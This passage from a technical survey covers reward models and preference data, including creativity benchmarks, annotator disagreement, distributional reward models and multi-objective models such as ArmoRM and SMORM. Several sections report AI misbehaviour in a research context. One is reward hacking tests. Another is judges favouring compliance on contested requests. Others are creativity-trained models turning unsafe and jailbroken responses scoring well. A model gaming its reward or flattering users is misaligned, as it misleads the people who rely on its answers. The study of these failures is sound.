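| Survey answers and the written profile | 61.3% |

The survey answers may have added almost nothing, even though they look about as useful as 90 past choices. o4-mini predicted the majority's choice about 68% of the time with no information about the readers. Individual readers often disagreed with the majority, so the same predictions would match a single reader's choices roughly 60% of the time.

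A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices did much better, predicting the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If someone guessed ten test pairs by coin flip, repeated this ten times independently and kept the best score, that score would average 74%. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so the inflation must be smaller, but a simpler model tested once reached only 62.4%.

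Some differences in taste are systematic. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated which features of a text predicted each reader's judgments and found two groups of readers, one with most of the general readers and the other with most of the literary critics and experts. Pooling the two groups' labels would raise the same problem as pooling Ruth's and Tomas's.

Some fiction data has separate labels for each criterion. *PREFINE* (2025) uses the Per-DOC dataset, in which readers compare two plots on one criterion at a time, such as surprise, character or the ending.

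### Can reward models judge creative writing?

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to the same prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To reduce the influence of timing, it must also have been posted later, with less time to collect votes. The researchers balanced the pairs by length because the more popular story was longer in 65% of the original pairs. They used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

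*WritingPreferenceBench*, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses written by language models, covering eight genres. After responses with serious errors were removed, trained annotators gave each remaining response a single score from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. Each pair needed a score gap of at least 1 point and agreement from two of three annotators.

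| Test | Kind of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Bradley–Terry reward model trained on LitBench | 78% |
| LitBench | Language model trained to name the winner | 78% |
| LitBench | Language model trained to reason first | 72% |
| LitBench | Best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Four existing reward models that output a score, average | 52.7% |
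| WritingPreferenceBench | Fourteen language-model judges, average | 53.9% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Three reward models that reason first, average | About 65% |

LitBench shows that a reward model can learn a particular community's taste. To test whether other readers shared that taste, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each. Crowdworkers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, a modest difference for stories from opposite ends of the ranking.

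The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench suggest that many reward models rely on errors that the benchmark removed. *Beyond Correctness* also concludes that reasoning before a verdict helps. Its abstract gives the accuracy of reasoning reward models as 81.8%, but that is one model's score in English, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. The models also had different training data, and one of the four that output a score was built for mathematics. LitBench is the fairer comparison because Fein and colleagues trained their models on the same pairs, and they found that reasoning reduced accuracy.

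Other WritingPreferenceBench results also need caution. Two reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The large differences between genres are partly due to small samples. Most of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that category probably had only 11 pairs.

Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests reward models on LitBench, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The second paper describes separate annotator scores for creativity, style and emotional resonance, but WritingPreferenceBench's original guidelines describe one overall score. If separate scores exist, they would be far more useful for studying creativity as an objective. The accuracies in the table come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so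 they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### How much of a preference can criteria capture?

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of people's shared preferences can be put into words. It uses a much larger collection of 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes, news articles and mathematical proofs.

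For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, they trained one model on scores for as many as 144 criteria, such as whether small moments of tension keep the reader going. Computer programs and a language model provided the scores. A second model could also learn directly from the stories. Spangher and colleagues measured both by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. The criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Since guessing gives 0.5, the criteria captured

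(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the full model could predict. This share depends on how the full model is measured. When the researchers removed the influence of cues unrelated to quality, its AUC fell towards 0.73, which would raise the share to about 72%. For expert best-of lists, the criteria did as well as the full model.

Two annotators then examined texts from several fields that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. Fein and colleagues also found twists and surprising humour in many of LitBench's winning stories. Novelty is hard to score from one text, but the full model was trained on many others, so its scores may reflect how common an idea is.

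These results are a reason to keep an overall label alongside separate ones for fiction, since a list of criteria may miss part of what readers like. They don't show that human creativity ratings would miss as much, because a person can rate a story as creative without being able to explain why, while the language model in this experiment had to apply a written description.

### Creativity against accuracy and safety

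These studies provide little measured evidence of a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. WritingPreferenceBench can't show one because it excludes inaccurate responses, and LitBench, LiteraryTaste and MuCE have no accuracy labels. Ismayilzada and colleagues did measure a loss of novelty when they added quality, but their quality score came from a general reward model and didn't isolate accuracy.

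Ismayilzada and colleagues informally observed that their creativity-trained models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt didn't ask for them, but they don't report how often. Creativity itself may not be the cause, because 424 of the training pairs came from MuCE's tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people think of ways to take revenge or sabotage someone. Retraining the models without those pairs would help show whether rewarding creativity makes a model less safe or whether the models just learned from harmful examples.

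## When annotators disagree: the individual labels behind two datasets

Before releasing them, the developers of most preference datasets average the annotators' answers, take a vote, or drop the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so users cannot tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual answers behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and read pairs on which the annotators disagreed to find out why.

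### Which pairs count as diverging

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. They chose the better response or declared a tie, and marked each choice as significantly or only slightly better. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the overall helpfulness scores that three to five annotators gave each response. They treated a difference of 1 point between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They also put back the samples that NVIDIA had removed because annotators disagreed.

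A pair diverges if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Suppose two annotators slightly prefer A, one slightly prefers B, and one declares a tie. This pair doesn't diverge, because none of the preferences is significant. If one of the votes for A had been significant, the pair would diverge.

By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 diverge. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

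Mistakes alone can make annotators disagree often, so these shares don't show that people want different things. If every annotator independently picked the better response 90% of the time, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs and three would split on 27%. This also suggests that MultiPref's share is higher partly because it has more annotators per pair. Someone has to look at the pairs to tell mistakes from differences in taste.

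### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a per-objective label would add |
|---|---|---|---|
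| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | A lot, if it asks which response is longer |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A lot, if it asks what the format is |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A lot, if it asks how technical the response is |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Little, since people disagree within the objective |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Almost nothing |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | A lot |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Some |
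| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | A lot, if safety is the issue |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% | Some, by showing whether safety is the issue |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | It shows where to check |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are unsurprising, since NVIDIA excluded unsafe content.

Separate labels are most useful when annotators could be split overall for several reasons. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there aren't any, and the other lists some. If two annotators chose each response, the overall labels would look the same as a two-two split over whether to use bullet points. With separate labels for safety and format, a reader could distinguish the two cases.

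A verbosity label is more useful when annotators judge how wordy a response is, as in HelpSteer2, than when they judge whether its length is good. Another user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. Annotators will all agree on which is wordier, so a split in their overall labels points to different priorities, like those of Ruth and Tomas. If they are asked which response has the better length, they will just split again.

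Labeling the responses cannot settle what an ambiguous prompt meant. Told to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model describes itself as a robust database and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Each response follows the instruction as some people read it, so annotators would disagree about instruction-following much as they did about overall preference. Replacing overall labels with creativity labels also wouldn't resolve a disagreement over which of two nonsense poems about refried beans is better, but it would at least show that the disagreement was about creativity.

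Accuracy is different because annotators can check a response against the facts. But if one annotator misses a mistake, the accuracy labels will conflict too, and the developer will need someone who knows the subject to resolve the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or interpretations of the prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement is therefore not error. This is a reasonable reading of the pairs, but the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, even when all annotators agree on the winner. To show that verbosity causes disagreement, the researchers would also need to know how often responses differ as much in length when annotators agree.

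MultiPref allows a partial check because each annotation also includes separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the dataset. If safety caused a split, the harmlessness labels should show it. These labels would be less useful for checking verbosity and format, because neither has its own label and annotators probably considered both when judging helpfulness.

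### Confident scores for contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are likely to disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training Llama 3 8B on either one aggregated label per pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models assigned to the response they scored higher. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.50.

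| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence on both but hardly helped them distinguish the two kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the models were most confident about the pairs on which annotators disagreed most sharply.

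This result differs from the example of Ruth and Tomas, whose pooled labels produced a score gap of zero, because there the reward model saw many verdicts on one pair. Here it had to predict from the text of a new pair that people would disagree. Contested pairs probably also contain obvious differences, such as a long answer beside a short one, and a model that has learned to favour one style will score them far apart.

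Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%). When people had disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who chooses to have a model refuse doubtful requests will therefore get a lower score for a policy that many annotators supported.

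### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that when annotators disagree in this way, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another. This holds if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the reward model can fit each score freely. The result covers any hidden context, including who gave a label and which objective that person had in mind.

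Suppose raters rank three stories about the Moon. A is accurate but dull. B is lively but has a small mistake. C is a clumsier version of B, though still livelier than A. Sixty percent of the raters care most about accuracy and rank the stories A, B, C. The other 40% care most about creativity and rank them B, C, A.

| Story | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
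| A | — | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | — | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | — | 20% |

A beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but B has the highest average, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages puts B's score 0.31 above A's, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would lead B by 0.41. The order of A and B therefore depends on C, which nobody ranks first, and language models often write several versions of nearly the same answer.

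B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the rule gives raters a reason to lie. If those who care about accuracy claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a company's chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes and +10 to the rest, the average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. Mentioning it therefore does more good than harm, but it loses in comparisons by 80% to 20%.

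A regression reward model trained on ratings would learn the average, provided that people's ratings reflected how much they cared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that no method can always recover even the order of the averages from comparisons alone. They also prove that comparisons and averages produce the same order if disagreement is random error that affects every response in the same way. Pooling comparisons is therefore a good way to deal with careless annotators, but it is risky when annotators want different things.

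### Predicting a range of scores

The distributional reward model that Zhang and colleagues favour predicts a normal distribution of scores for each response. The mean represents how highly people rate the response, and the variance represents how much they differ. The difference between two responses' scores is also normally distributed. The model counts a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these answers match the annotators' answers.

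Suppose two responses have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will declare a tie, 23% will have a significant preference for one response, and 23% will have a significant preference for the other. An ordinary reward model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

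Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, a smaller gap between its scores for the two responses is taken to predict more disagreement.

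| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strength too | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | — | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 AUROC on each dataset. It was about as accurate as the ordinary models at picking the preferred response on MultiPref, and slightly less accurate on HelpSteer2. An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, because the model would misjudge nearly four in ten such comparisons. Part of the gain arose because the ordinary models did worse than chance. NVIDIA's Nemotron, for example, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref. If a developer had treated its *large* gaps as a sign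 of disagreement, its AUROC would have been 0.600, almost as good as the distributional model's.

The model trained only on winners did worst of the three. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that winners alone don't determine the scale of the scores, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted winners and probabilities unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 with a spread of 1 gives the same prediction as a gap of 2 with a spread of 2. The cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for slight and significant preferences help fix the scale.

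Fang and colleagues instead add two yes/no labels to each response, one for whether it passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people think a response passes the low threshold and 50% think it passes the high one, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% think it passes the low threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the labels came from other AI models, so the gain may partly reflect information about quality already in those models.

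A normal distribution has only one peak, so if half the raters would give a story 1 and the other half would give it 5, the peak will be near 3, a score that nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It turns random noise into a possible score, and repeating this many times builds up a distribution. The predicted distributions had more peaks where repeated human annotations showed more disagreement.

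Using the predicted spread of scores can make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trained a distributional model on Anthropic's pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data, then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range. The model then preferred a jailbroken response to a safe one 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and was no less accurate on helpfulness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the jailbroken response 3.7% of the time, but it was useless for judging helpfulness.

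### Repeating the same judgment

A good deal of the disagreement between annotators could come from judgments that one person wouldn't repeat. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called that response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Two different people agreed about as often in the Peking team's data as one person did here, though some of the other answers may have been ties rather than reversals, and with so few comparisons the 68.0% could be off by about 10 points.

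Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent scores in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one participant had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no real opinion. That is plausible for a greeting, but PRISM participants saw up to four replies at once, so the score may have depended on how good the other replies were.

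The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When annotators rated two prompts with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits were poor predictors of inconsistency. Someone who rates every prompt 100 will never be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour people who find everything harmful.

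In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and then explained why. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail. This casts doubt on written reasons as evidence of what drove a choice. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one response and people forget what they have read.

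### Filtering out disagreement

Many projects respond to disagreement by removing it, as NVIDIA did when it kept only the closest annotations for HelpSteer2. The argument for this is that annotators get tired, stop paying attention or lack the knowledge to judge, and a reward model will learn their mistakes. Pan and colleagues formalize this argument by splitting the training loss into a part that fits people's true preferences and a part that fits errors. They also design a method that leaves suspicious labels out of training. Their software flagged 3.6% of labels in the first HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback.

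This argument assumes that each response has one true score, which isn't the case for Ruth and Tomas. A filter that flags labels inconsistent with the rest of the data can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual priorities.

Combining annotators' labels can greatly reduce a minority's influence. Suppose 20% of users want something different from everyone else, and a project draws three annotators at random for each pair. The minority's choice wins 20% of the time if the project uses one annotator's label, and 10% of the time if it takes a majority vote. If the project keeps only unanimous pairs, the minority's choice wins in 1.5% of those that remain.

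Filtering has had mixed results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed 72% of the time, and filtering the data generally made reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including. NVIDIA's filtering, by contrast, improved accuracy by about a point.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about chatbots that play characters, compares reward models trained with and without conflicting labels. Three annotators judged which response in each pair was more engaging. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs matched 70.9% of unanimous test labels, and one trained on all the labels, including conflicting ones, matched 70.6%. For a second type of reward model, the figures were 72.9% and 72.1%. Filtering made almost no difference, but the test used only unanimous pairs, so it didn't measure the effect on minority tastes.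 The researchers warn that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

A project can also keep split votes as proportions, so that a three-to-one vote becomes a target of 75%. When Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy than proportions on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE, a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). Proportions also gave much better probabilities on PPE, with an average squared error of 0.236, against 0.295 for majority labels. Always answering 50% would have given 0.250, so the model trained on majority labels was badly overconfident.

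Filtering out divisive prompts is easier to defend in tests than in training. Zhang and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise, but they recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks scored by language models. They used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, one such benchmark. For 21 of these prompts, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge model always preferred compliance.

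With per-objective labels, a project could handle disagreement differently for each objective. It could send conflicting accuracy labels to an expert, keep conflicting creativity labels as proportions, and treat a single "unsafe" vote as a reason for a second review.

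## Reward models with one output per objective: ArmoRM and its rivals

NVIDIA's five-output reward model combined its predictions with the same weights for every prompt. But safety should count for a lot when somebody asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and for very little when they want help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt.

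### Nineteen outputs from eight datasets

ArmoRM was trained on about 585,000 rated responses from eight datasets. The ratings cover 19 objectives, none of which is creativity. HelpSteer supplied its five ratings, UltraFeedback its four aspect ratings and overall score, and BeaverTails its safety flag. A dataset that rates computer code for qualities such as style and readability supplied five more objectives, and three other datasets supplied one overall score each. The eighth dataset, on mathematics, shared an objective with UltraFeedback.

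The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues converted every rating to a number from 0 to 1. A 3 out of 4 in HelpSteer becomes 0.75, and a safety flag becomes 1 or 0. They kept similar objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different guidelines.

No response has all 19 ratings. The squared-error loss counts only the ratings that exist, so a response from BeaverTails trains only the safety output. *Helpful or Safe?* compared this output's safety score with UltraFeedback's labels.

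Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which several of them had earlier helped to train as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They froze this model, so the ratings could not change its internal representation of each response, and fitted one linear formula per objective to predict the ratings from that representation.

### Correcting for length and choosing the weights

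Most of the outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues subtract some of the predicted verbosity from each output:

adjusted output = output − λ × verbosity

They choose a separate λ for each objective, so that the adjusted output has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's responses.

A small additional network, the gate, then sets the weights. It uses the main network's representation of the prompt alone to produce 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

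Suppose the prompt is the question about the neighbour's lock, and the response gives clear instructions. The example below uses invented numbers, with three objectives instead of 19 and a predicted verbosity of 0.5.

| Objective | Output | λ | Adjusted output | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
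| Safety | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 |

The instructions score 0.175. A short refusal with adjusted outputs of 0.16, 0.28 and 0.94 would score 0.80. If the weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which might suit a question about cooking, the same outputs would give the instructions 0.61 and the refusal 0.29.

Wang and colleagues had no labels for the right weights on any prompt, so they trained the gate on about a million overall comparisons from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss and keeping everything else frozen. They also multiplied the scores by a learned factor, initially 100, because the outputs are so close together. Without it, even the refusal's lead of 0.62 would imply a probability of only 0.65 that the refusal is preferred.

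So ArmoRM relies on overall labels twice, once for the network and once for the gate, and only the 19 formulas in between come from separate labels. The weights reflect what the annotators in those ten datasets tended to reward. They depend only on the prompt, so if Ruth and Tomas typed the same request for a Moon story, ArmoRM would rank the candidates identically for both.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. It gained about 11 points on both reasoning and difficult chat questions, but lost 2.5 on easy chat questions. We can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from the ratings. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs from a mathematical reasoning dataset, which could have improved the reasoning score whatever the outputs were. Wang and colleagues don't report results for fixed weights, or for a single new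 output trained on the gate's million pairs.

### One network trained on both kinds of label

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMORM, a reward model in which the separate attribute ratings can improve the underlying network, as they can't in ArmoRM. SMORM has one output for the overall preference and another set for the attribute ratings. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons and the squared error on ratings, and both losses adjust the shared network. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts and responses, which helps because overall comparisons are much easier to find than attribute ratings.

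Zhang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect a benefit. The first is a minimum for the average of a response's attribute scores:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

The constant c is positive if the ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall score. With c at 0.5 and ε at 1, an overall score of 6 guarantees an average of at least 2, while an overall score of 2 guarantees only 0. By this argument, a language model can't push up the overall score indefinitely while every attribute gets worse.

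Even with this guarantee, the response with the overall score of 2 could have the higher attribute average, since 0 is only the minimum for that average. An average can also hide a conflict, as it does for the two Moon stories.

The other result is that training on both kinds of label should reduce the error of every output, because both carry information about the same network parameters and so allow a more precise estimate of them. This holds for large amounts of data and assumes that a single set of parameter values is right for both tasks.

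The main experiments tested for reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without improving its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters against several reward models, using prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A "gold" model, which was a larger reward model trained on data from that source, scored the answers to check whether they were really improving. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 405 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

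ODIN, an earlier method with separate outputs for quality and length, did modestly well at best-of-n sampling, but its gold scores fell during reinforcement learning. Another method, GRM, had the opposite problem. SMORM's gold scores rose in both tests and were the highest. Its overall output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs, so the attribute ratings seem to have helped by improving the shared network. However, the gold model is also a reward model trained on overall preferences, so it could share some of the other models' mistakes.

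Joint training also raised accuracy on RewardBench. The attribute columns use the plain average of the attribute outputs.

| Base model and training data | Overall output, trained alone | Overall output, joint | Attribute outputs, trained alone | Attribute outputs, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
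| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

The joint models were trained on more data in every row, so the separate labels don't account for all of these gains. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the labels' effect. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on binarized UltraFeedback and another on the same comparisons plus UltraFeedback's original ratings. Adding the ratings raised accuracy from 52.9% to 56.4%, but neither model did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

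An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with a gate like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4% on RewardBench's four main categories, although it was trained on only 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000. Reaching that score on this benchmark evidently did not require pooling every available rating.

### A separate model for each principle

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the better response in each pair on one principle at a time, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Using a separate query for each principle avoids the anchoring that occurs when a model rates several criteria in one reply.

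During reinforcement learning, a scalarization function combined the scores into one reward. Williams compared seven such functions, which can rank the same responses very differently. For example, if response A scores 0.9 for factuality, 0.8 for empathy and 0.1 for conciseness, and response B scores 0.5 on all three, a function that averages the scores ranks A higher, while one that takes the lowest score ranks B higher.

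| Scalarization function | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |

The choice of function made no measurable difference to how well the combined scores predicted human preferences or to the quality of the trained assistants. Williams suggests that the benefit comes from splitting up the preference, not from the method of combining the scores. Another possibility is that few pairs were like A and B. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when one response is better on nearly every principle, all of these functions give it the higher score. Williams compared assistants trained with different functions only for GPT-2-medium, a small, old model, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

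Crowdworkers preferred, by a large margin, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with a separate preference model for each principle to one trained with a single preference model. When the separate models were tiny GPT-2 models, the assistant was about as good as the one trained with the single Llama-sized model. But in GPT-4's evaluations, the advantage of separate models shrank as the assistants got larger, and Williams warns that it may be smaller still for the most capable models.

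The separate models also exposed a flaw in the human data. To find weights for the weighted sum, Williams fitted a logistic regression to people's overall choices. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. Unlike with a single-score reward model, a developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new labels. The weighted sum then predicts those people's choices slightly less well.

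### Finding the objectives in overall comparisons

All these methods need labels for every objective. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that overall comparisons already contain several directions of preference, which developers can extract without further training. If they are right, developers can avoid much of the expense of separate labels.

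A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smallest model Luo and colleagues used. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Luo and colleagues discard the last layer and proceed as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen response's list. Call the difference z.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction in which z varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
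3. Treat each direction as a new last layer, which gives one score per direction.

Suppose each response is described by only two numbers, length and humour, and the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in four pairs are (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The annotators were evenly split on both length and humour, so the pairs cancel out and a Bradley–Terry model would learn nothing from them. PCA would return length as the first direction and humour as the second. Somebody who wants short, funny answers could then have a negative weight on length and a positive one on humour.

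The method sets the weights for a new user or objective from a few labelled comparisons. Each direction's weight is proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly that direction predicts those comparisons.

Luo and colleagues applied PCA to 550,000 pairs and used the first 100 directions. The table has their results for the objectives closest to creativity, accuracy and safety. The random directions went through the same weighting step.

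| Objective | Base model | Single score | Random directions | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Gemma 2B | 69.0% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Humour | Llama 3 8B | 90.5% | 90.6% | 99.1% |
| Linguistic creativity | Gemma 2B | 81.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Linguistic creativity | Llama 3 8B | 84.6% | 79.8% | 94.5% |
| Scientific rigour | Gemma 2B | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Scientific rigour | Llama 3 8B | 96.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
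| Safety | Gemma 2B | 75.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Safety | Llama 3 8B | 89.1% | 90.3% | 88.5% |

This casts serious doubt on the need to collect thousands of separate labels for humour and creativity. PCA added almost nothing for scientific rigour, and for safety it did slightly worse than random directions. But with a third model, Gemma 2 9B, PCA raised safety accuracy from 69.9% to 78.6%, compared with 75.3% for random directions.

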